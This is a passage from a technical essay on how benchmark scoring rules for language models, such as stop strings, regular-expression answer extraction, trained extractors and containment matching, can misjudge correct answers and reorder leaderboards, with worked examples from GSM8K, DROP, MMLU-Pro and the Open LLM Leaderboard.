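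Fixing the conversion alone would not have helped much. The post lists seven distinct words from the output, so one shared word would give an F1 of 2/(7+1), or 0.25. Cutting the output at the line break solves both problems, because the script then receives only "10".

The fault comes from doing the steps in the wrong order. If the script had replaced line breaks with spaces before looking for numbers, it would have read "10" as a separate word. According to the post, the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly. Systems built for DROP in 2019 probably rarely put a line break after a number, so the fault may not have mattered before.

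### Rescoring and removal

The team tested its explanation by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and recomputing the scores. The new DROP scores correlated well with the models' other results. This is decent evidence, but the low correlation was what had raised suspicion, so the test mainly shows that DROP now agreed with the other benchmarks. The individual outputs are more convincing, because a model that wrote the correct answer, "10", and then a stray passage had clearly got the question right.

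Rescoring could not recover the missing decimal digits, because generation had stopped at the decimal point and the models never wrote them. The team estimated that in 10% of cases the gold answer was a decimal and the model had written the correct digits before the point. Of the remaining outputs, another 40% ended in a number that may also have been cut off. The team would have had to regenerate more than half of the answers, including those spoiled by normalisation.

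That required a lot of compute. According to the post, the full three-benchmark update took eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP (the launch announcement had given the figure as one year). The team also didn't want to do a rerun before someone had written a correct version of the test, so it removed DROP from the leaderboard.

A single cutoff rule can lower two models' scores by very different amounts, depending on how often they write decimals and how they lay out their answers. The post therefore goes too far in arguing that rescoring at the line break gives no model an unfair advantage because the stop string had affected all of them. The same leaderboard provided a clear example of these unequal effects with GSM8K.

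### The colon in GSM8K

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, joined the leaderboard in the same update. Its stop strings were "Question:", "Question" and a plain colon. The first two were presumably meant to stop a model from inventing the next problem, though "Question" alone would have been enough. The colon was much more harmful because people and language models often put one just before a calculation, so the output could end before the calculation began.

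In the leaderboard's forum thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user described a model that had to find the average of three typing speeds. The model correctly worked out that the third speed was 57 words per minute and wrote "To find the average, we add the three speeds and divide by 3:". The program stopped the output there because the colon was a stop string. When the user ran the model without that stop string, it went on to compute 156 / 3 = 52 and gave the correct final answer, 52.

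A terse model that writes "(47 + 52 + 57) / 3 = 52" passes under the same rule. Cutting at the colon therefore lowers $c$, the form acceptance rate, most for models that introduce their calculations in words. The assumption that the answer comes first also fails in mathematics, where the final number normally comes at the end of the working, so almost any cut during the working removes it.

The losses could be large. In another forum thread, *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard*, a user noticed that the WizardMath models, trained for mathematics, scored between 2 and 12. Their developers had reported 64 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 81 for the 70-billion version. The user found unfinished answers among the failures, but the developers may also have used a different prompt, so the stop string doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.

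Better evidence came when Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the team acknowledged that the colon "unfairly pushed down the performance of many verbose models". Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K but did well on the hardest competition problems in MATH, so they could do the school arithmetic that GSM8K tests.

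### Why the faulty rule stayed

The leaderboard team knew about the colon cutoff for some time before it changed the rule. In the typing-speed thread, it replied that it used the harness unmodified so that anyone could reproduce the results exactly. EleutherAI had since changed the rule, but the team didn't have the resources to rerun more than 6,000 models.

Abacus AI, a company whose model had lost out, posted a corrected version of the code on the Hugging Face forum and asked the leaderboard team to adopt a newer harness. The team agreed that the fault tended to affect more verbose models. Another developer, DavidGF, found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored significantly lower on GSM8K with the leaderboard's version than with the newest one. The team explained that its version was a year old and used different stop strings and normalisation from the newest one.

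The team had a reasonable case for leaving the rule unchanged, because correcting it for new submissions only would have produced two sets of GSM8K scores that nobody could compare. But running every model under one rule makes scores reproducible without making them fair. For many models, readers were wrong to take a low GSM8K score as a sign of weak mathematics.

For the new leaderboard, the team spent a couple of weeks checking the benchmark code and outputs by hand and fixed stop strings that were too restrictive. Even after these fixes, chat versions sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than their base models, and the team suspected that chat training had made them too verbose. MATH also required a very specific output format, so scores still depended partly on how answers were formatted.

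### Line breaks in chat replies

A line break is the safest of the stop strings for short answers, but chat models often write an introduction that ends in a colon, then start a new line before giving the answer.

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested 31 models on nine benchmarks by giving them a list of examples to continue. This format suits base models, but the commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were available only as assistants, which tended to write long answers in the wrong format even with examples and explicit instructions. For some of these models, the team added an instruction that it was critical to follow the format of the preceding outputs. This helped, but some models still lost marks for correct answers because their answers were too wordy.

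Stanford's stored outputs include many replies that stop just before the answer. In the file of Claude 2.1's answers to questions about stories, 23 of the first 40 outputs end with a colon. One reads "Based on the passage, Kiriko was killed because:". Most likely, the model put a line break after the colon and the program ended the output there. Another eight stop at exactly 100 tokens, which must have been the limit.

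In several of the replies cut off after a colon, the model had already given its answer and was about to quote the passage as evidence. But token F1 is a poor way to distinguish these replies from the ones cut off before the answer. The unfinished sentence about Kiriko gave no reason for the killing but scored 0.18, presumably because it shared words with a gold answer. A reply that correctly named John Barton as the murderer of Harry Carson scored only 0.07, because the model went on to explain how another character found out. On the same question, the much smaller Qwen1.5 7B wrote "John Barton" and scored 1, according to Stanford's file for that model.

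A different stop string would have helped little. The first sentence of Claude's reply has 14 words after normalisation and ends with the murderer's name. Cutting at the full stop would raise F1 to 4/16, or 0.25, but the exact-match score would still be 0. Cutting at the comma would leave only "Based on the passage".

Liang and colleagues defend being strict about format because format matters when a program, not a person, receives the answer. That argument is fair when the prompt states the format. An instruction to follow the examples, for instance, gives a model a fair chance to leave out the introduction. The argument is weaker when the prompt never mentions the stop string, as on GSM8K, where models were not told to avoid colons.

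The strictness also affected the ranking. GPT-4 came first and GPT-4 Turbo did worse, which the team attributes to Turbo's weaker instruction-following. The team doesn't separate the effect of cut-off answers from the effect of extra words.

### Limits on words, characters and lines

A word limit needs no stop string, so it leaves decimals and initials whole if they fit. But under exact match, no single limit works for a benchmark whose answers differ in length. With $k = 1$, the script correctly turns "Paris is the capital" into "Paris", but it also turns "New York City" into "New". With $k = 3$, it keeps "New York City" whole but cuts the Paris answer only to "Paris is the", which does not match "Paris".

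A word limit is more useful with token F1, because it bounds the penalty for rambling. If a gold answer of $n$ words lies within the first $k$ words of the output, the score can't fall below

$$\frac{2n}{n+k}$$

If a reply is cut to five words and those words include a one-word gold answer, its token-level F1 is at least 0.33, however long the original reply was. But if the model starts with "Based on the passage, the answer is", the answer is cut off and the score is zero. A word limit works better if the script checks whether the first $k$ words contain a gold answer, rather than requiring all of them to match it.

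Limits can also enter a study by accident. In the test on Indian financial regulation, Pall's logs stored each answer only up to a character limit, which differed between models. Of the 4,128 answers that the model grader later judged, 554 (13.4%) were exactly as long as their model's limit, so the logs had probably cut them off. The share was 31.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a limit of 200 characters, and 0.3% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, after a repair that raised their limits. The difference therefore depends on the logging as well as on how much each model wrote.

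Pall then checked whether the cuts could explain the main result, in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last by string matching but did well with a grader. On the 190 of 344 questions where every model had stayed below its limit, the DeepSeek model still came last by string matching, with 70.0%, and tied with four others for first place with the grader's help, at 98.4%. So the cuts didn't cause the reversal. All 12 models answered these questions briefly, and the questions may have been easier than the rest, but any evaluator with stored outputs could easily repeat the check.

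A line limit can also separate what a model knows from whether it stops in time. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) studied code completion, where a model sees the code before and after a gap and writes what belongs between. A model may fill the gap correctly but then keep writing, which fails exact match, so the study scored only the first few lines of each completion.

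Fine-tuning used examples that end where the gap ends, so it also taught the models to stop there. Without cutting the output, any gain over the original models from better stopping would look like a gain from better code. With the output cut, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder still gained 18.8 points of exact match on Delulu, a benchmark of invented function names and similar errors, so it had also learned to write better code.

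Short code has the advantage that the answer really does come first. The same rule would not be so harmless on chat replies.

### Other languages and other layouts

Stop strings chosen for English work differently in other languages. Dutch, German and French write the decimal 12.25 as "12,25", so cutting at a comma truncates it, while cutting at a full stop doesn't. German and Dutch often separate thousands with a full stop, so cutting at the first one reduces "1.001.360" to "1". German also puts a full stop after ordinal numbers, so the same cut reduces "3. Oktober 1990" to "3". Chinese and Japanese normally end sentences with "。", so a script that cuts at the English full stop leaves all the filler in place. A model that answers equally well in two languages can therefore get different scores.

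Cutting at line breaks avoids most of these problems, but evaluators still have to choose how many to require. A user of ScandEval, a suite of tests in several European languages, complained in a GitHub issue about its results on SQuAD-NL, a Dutch version of SQuAD. ScandEval stopped the output only at two line breaks in a row. The user's base model put one line break after each answer and then made up a new passage, so the answer "50%" was followed by the start of a text about the Black Death.

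The user changed the code to delete everything after the first line break or other stop string. With the same model, the two scores, apparently exact match and F1, rose from 0.00 and 14.18 to 46.58 and 62.01. The user described the results as "quite bad" before the change and "pretty decent" after it.

The suite's maintainer found the behaviour odd, because the prompts put a blank line between examples and base models usually copy that format. The maintainer was willing to consider stopping at a single line break for every model, but refused to make the setting optional because each model would then have several scores. This was the right policy, because developers who could choose the stop string would pick whichever one gave their own model the highest score.

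### Cutting stored outputs instead of stopping the model

Many of these failures were hard to repair because the program applied the stop string during generation. Ending an answer at the first full stop saves computing time, but the rest of the answer is never generated. Hugging Face could rescore "10\n\nPassage" by cutting it at the line break, but it could not recover what the model would have written after "12", where generation had stopped.

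The alternative is to let the model finish, store the whole output and cut a copy. An evaluator can then score the same outputs with several stop strings and see whether the ranking changes. This takes little extra computation for short answers, but a base model with no stop string may keep generating new questions until it reaches the token cap. A stop string that marks the start of the next example, such as "Passage:" for DROP, prevents most of this extra text and is much less likely to occur inside an answer.

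Programs can also record why each output ended. Stanford's evaluation software reports the share of outputs ended by a stop string separately from the share ended by the model. A high share of stop-string endings is normal for a base model working through a list of examples. A chat model normally ends its own replies, so a high share is a reason to read the outputs before trusting the score.

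## Extracting the final answer with patterns

A rule that keeps only the start of an output fails when the model reasons before it answers. For such outputs, evaluators use answer extraction, in which a script searches the whole text for the part that looks like a final answer and scores only that part.

The search normally uses regular expressions, which are short formulas for a shape of text. The expression `[0-9]+` matches any unbroken run of digits. `The answer is ([0-9]+)` matches those three words followed by a number, and the script keeps only the part in round brackets. Models announce their answers in many ways, so most scripts try several patterns in a fixed order and stop at the first that matches:

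1. An explicit marker that the prompt asked for, such as `<answer>B</answer>` or the LaTeX box `\boxed{42}`.
2. An announcement, such as "the answer is 42".
3. A looser fallback, usually the last number or letter in the output.
4. Failure, which normally scores zero.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a script that extracts GSM8K answers by trying a series of patterns. It looks first for ### or ####, then "ANSWER:", then "answer is", then other phrases such as "final answer", and finally a number near the end of the text.

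A strict rule accepts only the required form, while a flexible rule also tries fallback patterns. Fallbacks raise the form acceptance rate $c$, but they can also raise $f$, the share of wrong answers marked correct.

### Filters in lm-evaluation-harness

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness extracts answers with filters, which process a model's stored output before scoring. The filters run in sequence, each on the previous one's output. In an example from the guide *Filters*, the first filter applies the pattern `The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, and the second, `take_first`, keeps one result if the model answered the same question several times.

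Small differences in a pattern can change whether an answer is scored as correct. The pattern above matches any run of digits, full stops and commas, so it extracts "18." from "The answer is 18." Exact match then fails unless the task ignores the full stop. A later example in the guide requires the match to end in a digit, which gives "18".

A task can have several chains of filters, and the harness runs them all on the same outputs and reports a separate score for each. In one of the guide's examples, a model answers every GSM8K problem 64 times. One chain scores the first answer, another scores the most common of all 64, and a third scores the most common of the first eight. An evaluator can compare a strict rule with a flexible one in the same way, without running the model twice.

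A chain's name may not show how strict it is, however. The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Scoring & Metrics* shows a "strict-match" chain that extracts the number after "The answer is" and a "flexible-match" chain that only ignores capitalization. If the gold answer is "18", the output "The answer is 18" passes the strict chain but fails the flexible one, which doesn't remove "The answer is".

### The two GSM8K rules

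The harness's real GSM8K task also has two chains. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes the strict one as taking the first number after ####, the marker that GSM8K's own solutions put before the final answer. The flexible one takes the last thing in the output that looks like a number. That can be a single digit, or a longer string made up of digits, dollar signs, points and commas. As regular expressions, they are:

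```
strict-match:      #### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)
flexible-extract:  (-?[$0-9.,]{2,})|(-?[0-9]+)
```

The `-?` allows a minus sign, `{2,}` means "two or more of these characters", and the upright bar means "or". All six outputs below are correct, but the rules agree on only one of them:

| Output | Gold answer | Strict rule extracts | Flexible rule extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | 18 | 18 | 18 |
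| `She earns 18 dollars` | 18 | nothing | 18 |
| `#### $21` | 21 | nothing | `$21` |
| `#### 594`, then on a new line `Confidence: 95%` | 594 | 594 | 95 |
| `She earns 18 dollars for 3 hours of work` | 18 | nothing | 3 |
| `She earns 18 dollars. Let me know if you need more help...` | 18 | nothing | `...` |

The dollar sign in the third row is harmless if the task ignores dollar signs when comparing answers. In the last row, the rule matches the three dots at the end of the closing line as a run of points and returns them instead of the answer. *Same Answer, New Box* found that, among responses containing no digits, the rule returned bare punctuation for 0.98% and reported failure for the rest.

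The outputs with `#### $21` and the confidence line come from *vSkipper* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their layers to run faster. The modified model scored 5.53 points below the original under the flexible rule but 5.31 points above it under the strict one. The modified model often added a confidence figure, which caused errors under the flexible rule. With a chat template, 271 of the original model's outputs (20.5%) had no answer that the strict rule could extract. The researchers settled on a combined rule, which uses the strict result where there is one and the flexible result otherwise.

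*zip2zip++* (2026), which tests ways to compress the text a model processes, uses almost the same combination. Its results for Phi-3.5-mini show how much a strict rule can exaggerate a loss. The last column gives the strict score divided by the flexible one, a rough estimate of $c$.

| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | Strict score | Flexible score | Approximate $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
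| zip2zip | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| zip2zip++ | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

zip2zip++ lowers the model's score by about 40% under the strict rule but by about 9% under the flexible rule, so most of the strict loss comes from missing #### markers rather than wrong arithmetic. However, the plain last-number rule was not a safe replacement. It extracted the wrong number from 275 of one model's 1,319 outputs and scored that model at 0.49, lower than even the strict rule's 0.66.

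A rule that looks more permissive can produce a lower score than a strict one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) generated one set of GSM8K answers with Qwen3-8B and scored the same answers under three rules. The last-number rule gave 90.37% and the strict #### rule 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, probably because equals signs also appear throughout the working. The highest and lowest scores differ by almost 36 points, or about 470 of the 1,319 questions.

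### Whether to guess at all

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, argues against fallbacks. It recommends asking for the answer in a box, reading only the box, and recording a failure if the box is missing or malformed. A last-number fallback finds a number in nearly every output, but the number may be an intermediate figure, and the fallback hides cases where the model ran out of tokens before answering.

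This is good advice for a developer who controls the prompt and wants to notice broken outputs. It is less good for comparing models from different companies, since a model that solves the problem and forgets the box gets the same zero as one that can't do the problem. The evaluator can report the share of failures next to the score, which at least shows readers where the zeros came from. (Some evaluators leave unparsed answers out of the denominator instead, which creates a different bias.)

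*Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) uses a more careful extractor, which accepts marked answers, boxes, explicit answer clauses, and replies that consist only of a number and a unit. It collects every answer it recognises and returns one only if they all agree. If a reply contains "the answer is 12" and later has 14 in a box, the extractor leaves the question unresolved. The script compares the number with the gold answer only after this step, so it can't pick a candidate because it is correct.

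### Finding, parsing and comparing

A scoring script extracts the answer from a response, converts the extracted text into a mathematical object, and then checks whether that object equals the gold answer. A correct mathematical answer can fail at any of these stages, and Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents failures at all three.

The leaderboard's MATH-Hard test had 1,324 problems, with five worked examples in each prompt. A model had to end its response with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." A scoring script then passed the answer to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, and compared the result with the gold answer. Math-Verify replaced this procedure.

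| Stage | Case | Old script | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | "So it's 1/9" | found nothing | 1/9 |
| Finding | "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" | found nothing | 5 |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | failed | a union of two intervals |
| Comparing | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparing | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

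Only the first stage, finding the answer, has much to do with verbosity. A model that wrote only the union of intervals would still have failed. Better patterns or a clearer prompt fix that first stage, while the other two need better mathematical software.

In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points). Hugging Face attributes this to answers in the form of sets and matrices, which cause parsing and comparison problems. Some models gained nearly 90 points on these two subjects.

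The change varied widely around the average between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models typically put their answers in a box that the old script couldn't read. If the new scores are about right, the old procedure had accepted little more than a third of DeepSeek's correct answers. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models in the lead. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

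The direction of these changes is convincing, since "\boxed{5}" is clearly an answer of 5, but their exact size is less certain. The announcement gives no count of wrong answers that the new procedure accepts and no breakdown of the 4.66 points across the three stages. Its table of repaired examples lists Math-Verify's reading of "\boxed{41}" as 4, which is either a typo or a bug. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is also a choice, and a question that asks for an exact fraction might require rejecting the decimal.

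### Picking out a letter

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid most of this trouble, because the answer is a single letter. But letters occur all over ordinary text. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with ten options per question, shows the problem well. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, give its patterns in order:

1. `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`, which takes a letter after "answer is", with or without brackets.
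2. `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])`, which takes a letter after "answer:".
3. `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)`, which takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone.

If these fail, the script picks an option at random.

The first two patterns don't require the letter to stand alone, so they extract G from "The answer is Gravity", whatever option G is. The third pattern extracts "I" from "The best choice is C. I hope this helps", and I is a valid option on a test with ten options.

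The random choice is right one time in ten, so it gives some credit to replies with no answer. It also discards most of the credit for correct answers that the patterns miss. If 17% of a model's outputs reached the random step and 70% of those contained the right answer, the model would get on average 1.7 points for them instead of 11.9. The same outputs can also get a different score each time the script runs, unless it fixes the random seed.

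Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters in the prompt with dashes and asked models to repeat the chosen option in full. Their revised patterns look for the text after "answer is", then after "answer:", then for an option quoted word for word, and finally take the last sentence of the output. A small model then picks the option closest in meaning to the extracted text. The table shows how often two of these steps supplied the answer on MMLU-Pro for six of the 13 models.

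| Model | Text after "answer is" | Last sentence of the output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75% | 17.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75% | 9.78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82% | 3.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.81% | 3.30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.62% | 0.25% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75% | 0.12% |

The paper describes the last-sentence step as rarely used. That is fair for most of the models, but the step determined about one answer in six for the first model in the table. Nowak and colleagues read some of the DeepSeek outputs and found mainly layout faults, such as missing spaces. They needed a random choice only once in the whole test. This failure rate is low partly because some option is always closest under a similarity measure, so the procedure returns an answer even if the last sentence is "Let me know if you'd like more detail".

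### How well patterns agree with human readers

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) report the best direct check in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four annotators then read 1,000 of the replies and labeled each with the intended answer option or as having no valid answer.

The table shows how well each method agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A score of 100 means perfect agreement. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers. The last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other.

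| Prompt | Patterns | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason step by step | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Required answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Patterns extract answers almost as well as people do when the prompt specifies the answer's format. They do worst when the model reasons at length, which is when evaluators most need them. The patterns found no match in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies, compared with 0.6% of the replies with a required format.

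These misses hid a benefit of step-by-step reasoning on this test. When patterns extracted the answers, models averaged 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% when they simply had to answer in a required format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, respectively. On science and mathematics questions, the patterns missed 11.3% of the step-by-step replies.

An evaluation can skip extraction and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token. *Same Answer, New Box* points out that the harness's standard MMLU task works this way. This method measures what the model would say before any reasoning, and it agreed poorly with what models wrote. Kappa was 74.7 for questions alone and 94.1 with a required format.

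### Trained extractors

*xFinder* (2024), which introduced the extractor in the table, warned that models might learn to write in whatever form the patterns could read, and so gain points without knowing more. The researchers built a dataset of model replies with the key answer labelled and trained small language models on it. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted the right answer 93.42% of the time, compared with 74.38% for the best set of patterns they tested.

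Molfese and colleagues confirmed the advantage a year later but also found that xFinder rarely detects when a reply has no valid answer. In one example, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then gave "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators labelled the reply invalid, but xFinder accepted it. The team then built 1,000 replies whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning and 1,000 that supported several options. The larger xFinder model marked 1.9% of the first kind and 10.9% of the second as invalid, while the smaller one marked less than 1% of either.

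xFinder is harder to defend in the next test than on the figurines, where the model did state a final answer. The researchers wrote replies that didn't settle on any option. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the larger xFinder assigned a letter to 67.6% of the replies in one version of this test, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. More than half of these replies would therefore have been scored as right, apparently because xFinder had answered the questions itself.

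The researchers designed these replies to cause errors, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary outputs, where xFinder still agreed with people at least as well as the patterns did. But the errors are predictable. An extractor that is shown the question and options, and can answer the question itself, will tend to turn a muddled reply into a correct one. Nowak and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing only the extracted text with the options. Model graders judge the whole reply against the gold answer, without a separate extraction step.

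### Patterns that suit some models

People write extraction patterns to match the outputs they have. A list built from Llama replies will contain the phrases that Llama models use, so a new model that formats its answers differently loses points until somebody notices. This happened to DeepSeek's boxed answers on the leaderboard.

The same can happen when someone moves a rule to a new benchmark. *Same Answer, New Box* documents an extractor that looks for the last box, then the last "the answer is", then the last "final answer is" in English or Chinese, and then the last number. On MMLU-Pro, it keeps only the last letter from A to E in the result. Half of the ten options are outside that range, so a model that correctly chooses G can't get credit.

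Training can also create this bias. Oumi, which publishes training software, uses the strict #### pattern to compute a model's reward on GSM8K, with a code comment that the rule also tests formatting. A model trained with that reward learns to write the marker as well as solve the problems. This gives it an advantage over models without that training on any test that uses the same pattern, and part of its apparent gain comes from a higher $c$.

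Adding more patterns reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it. On GSM8K, the *LFM2 Technical Report* uses a looser score that accepts any answer containing the right one, because Google's competing Gemma 3 models had done badly under strict scoring. The report keeps strict scoring on GSM-Plus, a variation of GSM8K that uses the same patterns, so readers can't assume that Gemma 3 got equal treatment there.

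### Changing the rule after seeing the outputs

Most extraction rules go through several versions, and there is often a good reason. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tested 24 models and model settings on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. Models could reason freely but had to put their letter in an answer tag. The strict rule read only a well-formed tag. After examining how the models laid out their replies, the researchers added a soft rule with these steps:

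1. Read a tag that contains just the letter.
2. Take the first letter from A to D inside a tag that contains more, such as `<answer>A.</answer>`.
3. Accept a bare letter without a tag.
4. Accept a letter at the start, followed by punctuation and text.
5. Accept an explicit phrase of the form "answer is X".

Anything else scores zero. The paper charts the share of each model's replies that each step caught, ordering the models by how reliably they wrote the tag. This is useful because the soft rule can only help models that break the format. But the main results give one accuracy per model and language setting, so they don't show how many points each model gained from the soft rule.

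Most of the added steps look harmless, but the second can extract an answer the model never gave. The prompt shows the required form as `<answer>A/B/C/D</answer>`. If a model copied this placeholder, the strict rule would extract nothing, but the soft rule would extract "A". Matching the phrase "answer is X" may also help less in the other 90 languages, where a model could write "La respuesta es B".

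Romanou and colleagues changed their rule for a reason that didn't depend on which model won. But the same freedom lets a researcher keep adjusting the rule until the preferred model comes out ahead, perhaps without meaning to. In *vSkipper*, the choice between two standard rules decided whether a modification appeared to lower the score by five points or raise it by five, so a researcher could get the result they wanted without inventing a dishonest pattern. Checking only the failures of one's own model has a similar effect, because each repair raises that model's score and leaves the others unchanged.

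*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) handled a failed extraction rule well. The study compared versions of a model that store their working memory with different precision. It had committed to a strict rule that required "The answer is" and a number, but this rule failed on 266, 227 and 256 test outputs from the three versions. The researchers then rescored the saved outputs with a last-number rule. Two of the versions now differed by only two correct answers, 816 against 818. The paper labels the rescoring as an analysis made after the failures were known and keeps the strict result as the main one.

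To limit this freedom, an evaluator can choose the rule using a small sample of replies from every model, have people read the replies where the strict and flexible rules disagree, and then score the rest once. If two models swap ranks depending on the rule, the replies people read will show whether one model gave more correct answers or only put its answers where the script could extract them.

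## Accepting any output that contains the gold answer

An extraction script has to work out which part of a reply is the final answer, and it often picks the wrong part. A containment match skips that step. The script searches the whole output for a gold answer and gives full marks if it finds one anywhere, so "The answer is Paris" and "Paris, the capital of France" both pass. With $o$ for the output, $G$ for the set of gold answers and $n$ for normalisation, the rule is

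$$\mathrm{CM}(o, G) = \max_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}[\,n(g) \text{ occurs inside } n(o)\,]$$

Papers use several names for this rule. *R1-Searcher* (2025), which describes a method for training models to search, calls it "cover exact match". *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls it "answer recall".

Plain containment compares characters, so it finds "10" inside "2010". Matching whole words prevents this, and the simplest way to do it is to add a space to the start and end of each normalised string before searching, since " 10 " does not occur in " it opened in 2010 ".

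Token recall, the recall component of token F1, is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the output. Unlike a containment match, it gives partial credit and doesn't require the words to appear together or in order. If the gold answer is "John Kennedy", the output "John F. Kennedy" fails a containment match because of the middle initial, but its token recall is 1. Extra words don't reduce token recall, so evaluators use it for verbose models.

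A windowed version searches only the first $k$ words of the output, so the gold answer can follow a short introduction but doesn't count if it appears only later.

### Wrong answers that pass

None of the outputs below gives the gold answer as its answer, but each passes at least one version of the rule.

| Gold answer | Output | Plain containment | Whole words | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
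| 10 | It opened in 2010 | match | no match | 0 |
| no | The cause is unknown | match | no match | 0 |
| US | Russia | match | no match | 0 |
| Paris | It is not Paris but Lyon | match | match | 1 |
| 1975 | 1974, 1975 or 1976 | match | match | 1 |
| New York | The new king was crowned in York | no match | no match | 1 |

Whole-word matching fixes the first three rows. It can't fix the denial or the list of years, because the gold answer appears in both as a separate word. Yes-or-no questions are especially risky, since "There is no doubt that both are American" contains the word "no" but means yes.

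The "US" row shows a drawback of long gold lists. An extra alias for the United States does little harm under exact match, but under plain containment "US" matches "Russia", "Australia" and "because".

Whole-word matching can miss correct answers. SQuAD's normalisation deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "Paris-based" becomes "parisbased" and no longer contains "Paris" as a word. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a scoring script for those languages needs another way to find word boundaries.

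Plain containment can accept a correct answer by accident. In the study by Ho and colleagues, a model answered "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" where the gold answer was "2". The rule would accept that reply only because "25" contains a 2, so it would also accept the wrong answer "Three field goals between 25 and 40 yards".

### Why longer outputs gain

Under containment scoring, adding text to the end of an output can turn a miss into a match but never a match into a miss. Containment therefore favours wordy models, whereas exact match penalises them.

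Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to an event having happened in 1975, 30% to 1974 and 15% to 1976, and that these probabilities are accurate. Its answer will pass 50% of the time if it names only the most likely year, but 95% of the time if it names all three, even though it has no more information about the date.

Accepting a small share of wrong answers is enough to change a ranking. In the earlier formula, a score is $ac + (1-a)f$, where $a$ is true accuracy, $c$ the share of correct answers the rule accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If containment accepts every correct answer from two models, $c = 1$ for both. A terse model with $a = 0.65$ and $f = 0.02$ then scores 65.7%, while a wordy model with $a = 0.60$ and $f = 0.20$ scores 68% and ranks higher despite being less accurate.

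The number of possible answers in an output matters more than its length. A polite opening lengthens the output without adding any possible answers, unlike a paragraph of dates, which adds many.

### Length limits from TREC to Toolformer

Capping the length of the text that can contain the answer limits this bias, and evaluators did so long before chat models. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, held the first large test of systems that answer questions on any subject. Systems returned strings of up to 250 bytes, about a paragraph, in one condition and up to 50 bytes, roughly eight English words, in the other. People judged whether each string answered the question.

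According to NIST's *Overview*, fairly simple "bag-of-words" methods, which ignore word order, were adequate under the 250-byte limit, but the 50-byte limit required more sophisticated processing. Voorhees and Tice (2000) likewise found that explicit linguistic processing worked better under the shorter limit. This makes sense because a system that returns a whole paragraph can be marked correct without identifying which words in it are the answer. The most accurate systems answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly.

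Human judging was slow, and Voorhees and Tice found that assessors legitimately disagreed even about short factual answers. Breck, Burger and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, soon automated the job with a program called Qaviar. It reduced the important words of the gold answer to their stems and counted a response as correct if it contained a high enough share of them, which is token recall with a threshold. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* reports that Qaviar agreed with human judges 93% to 95% of the time. Its ranking of 41 systems had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.920 with the human ranking, close to the 0.956 between human assessors.

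Modern windowed matching counts words instead of bytes. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, tested a model that learns to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. They compared it with base models and gave none of them example answers, so the models had no way to know how short a reply should be. The scoring rule depended on the test:

| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| LAMA (statements with the last word missing) and two sets of questions about dates and changing facts | correct word within the first 5 words |
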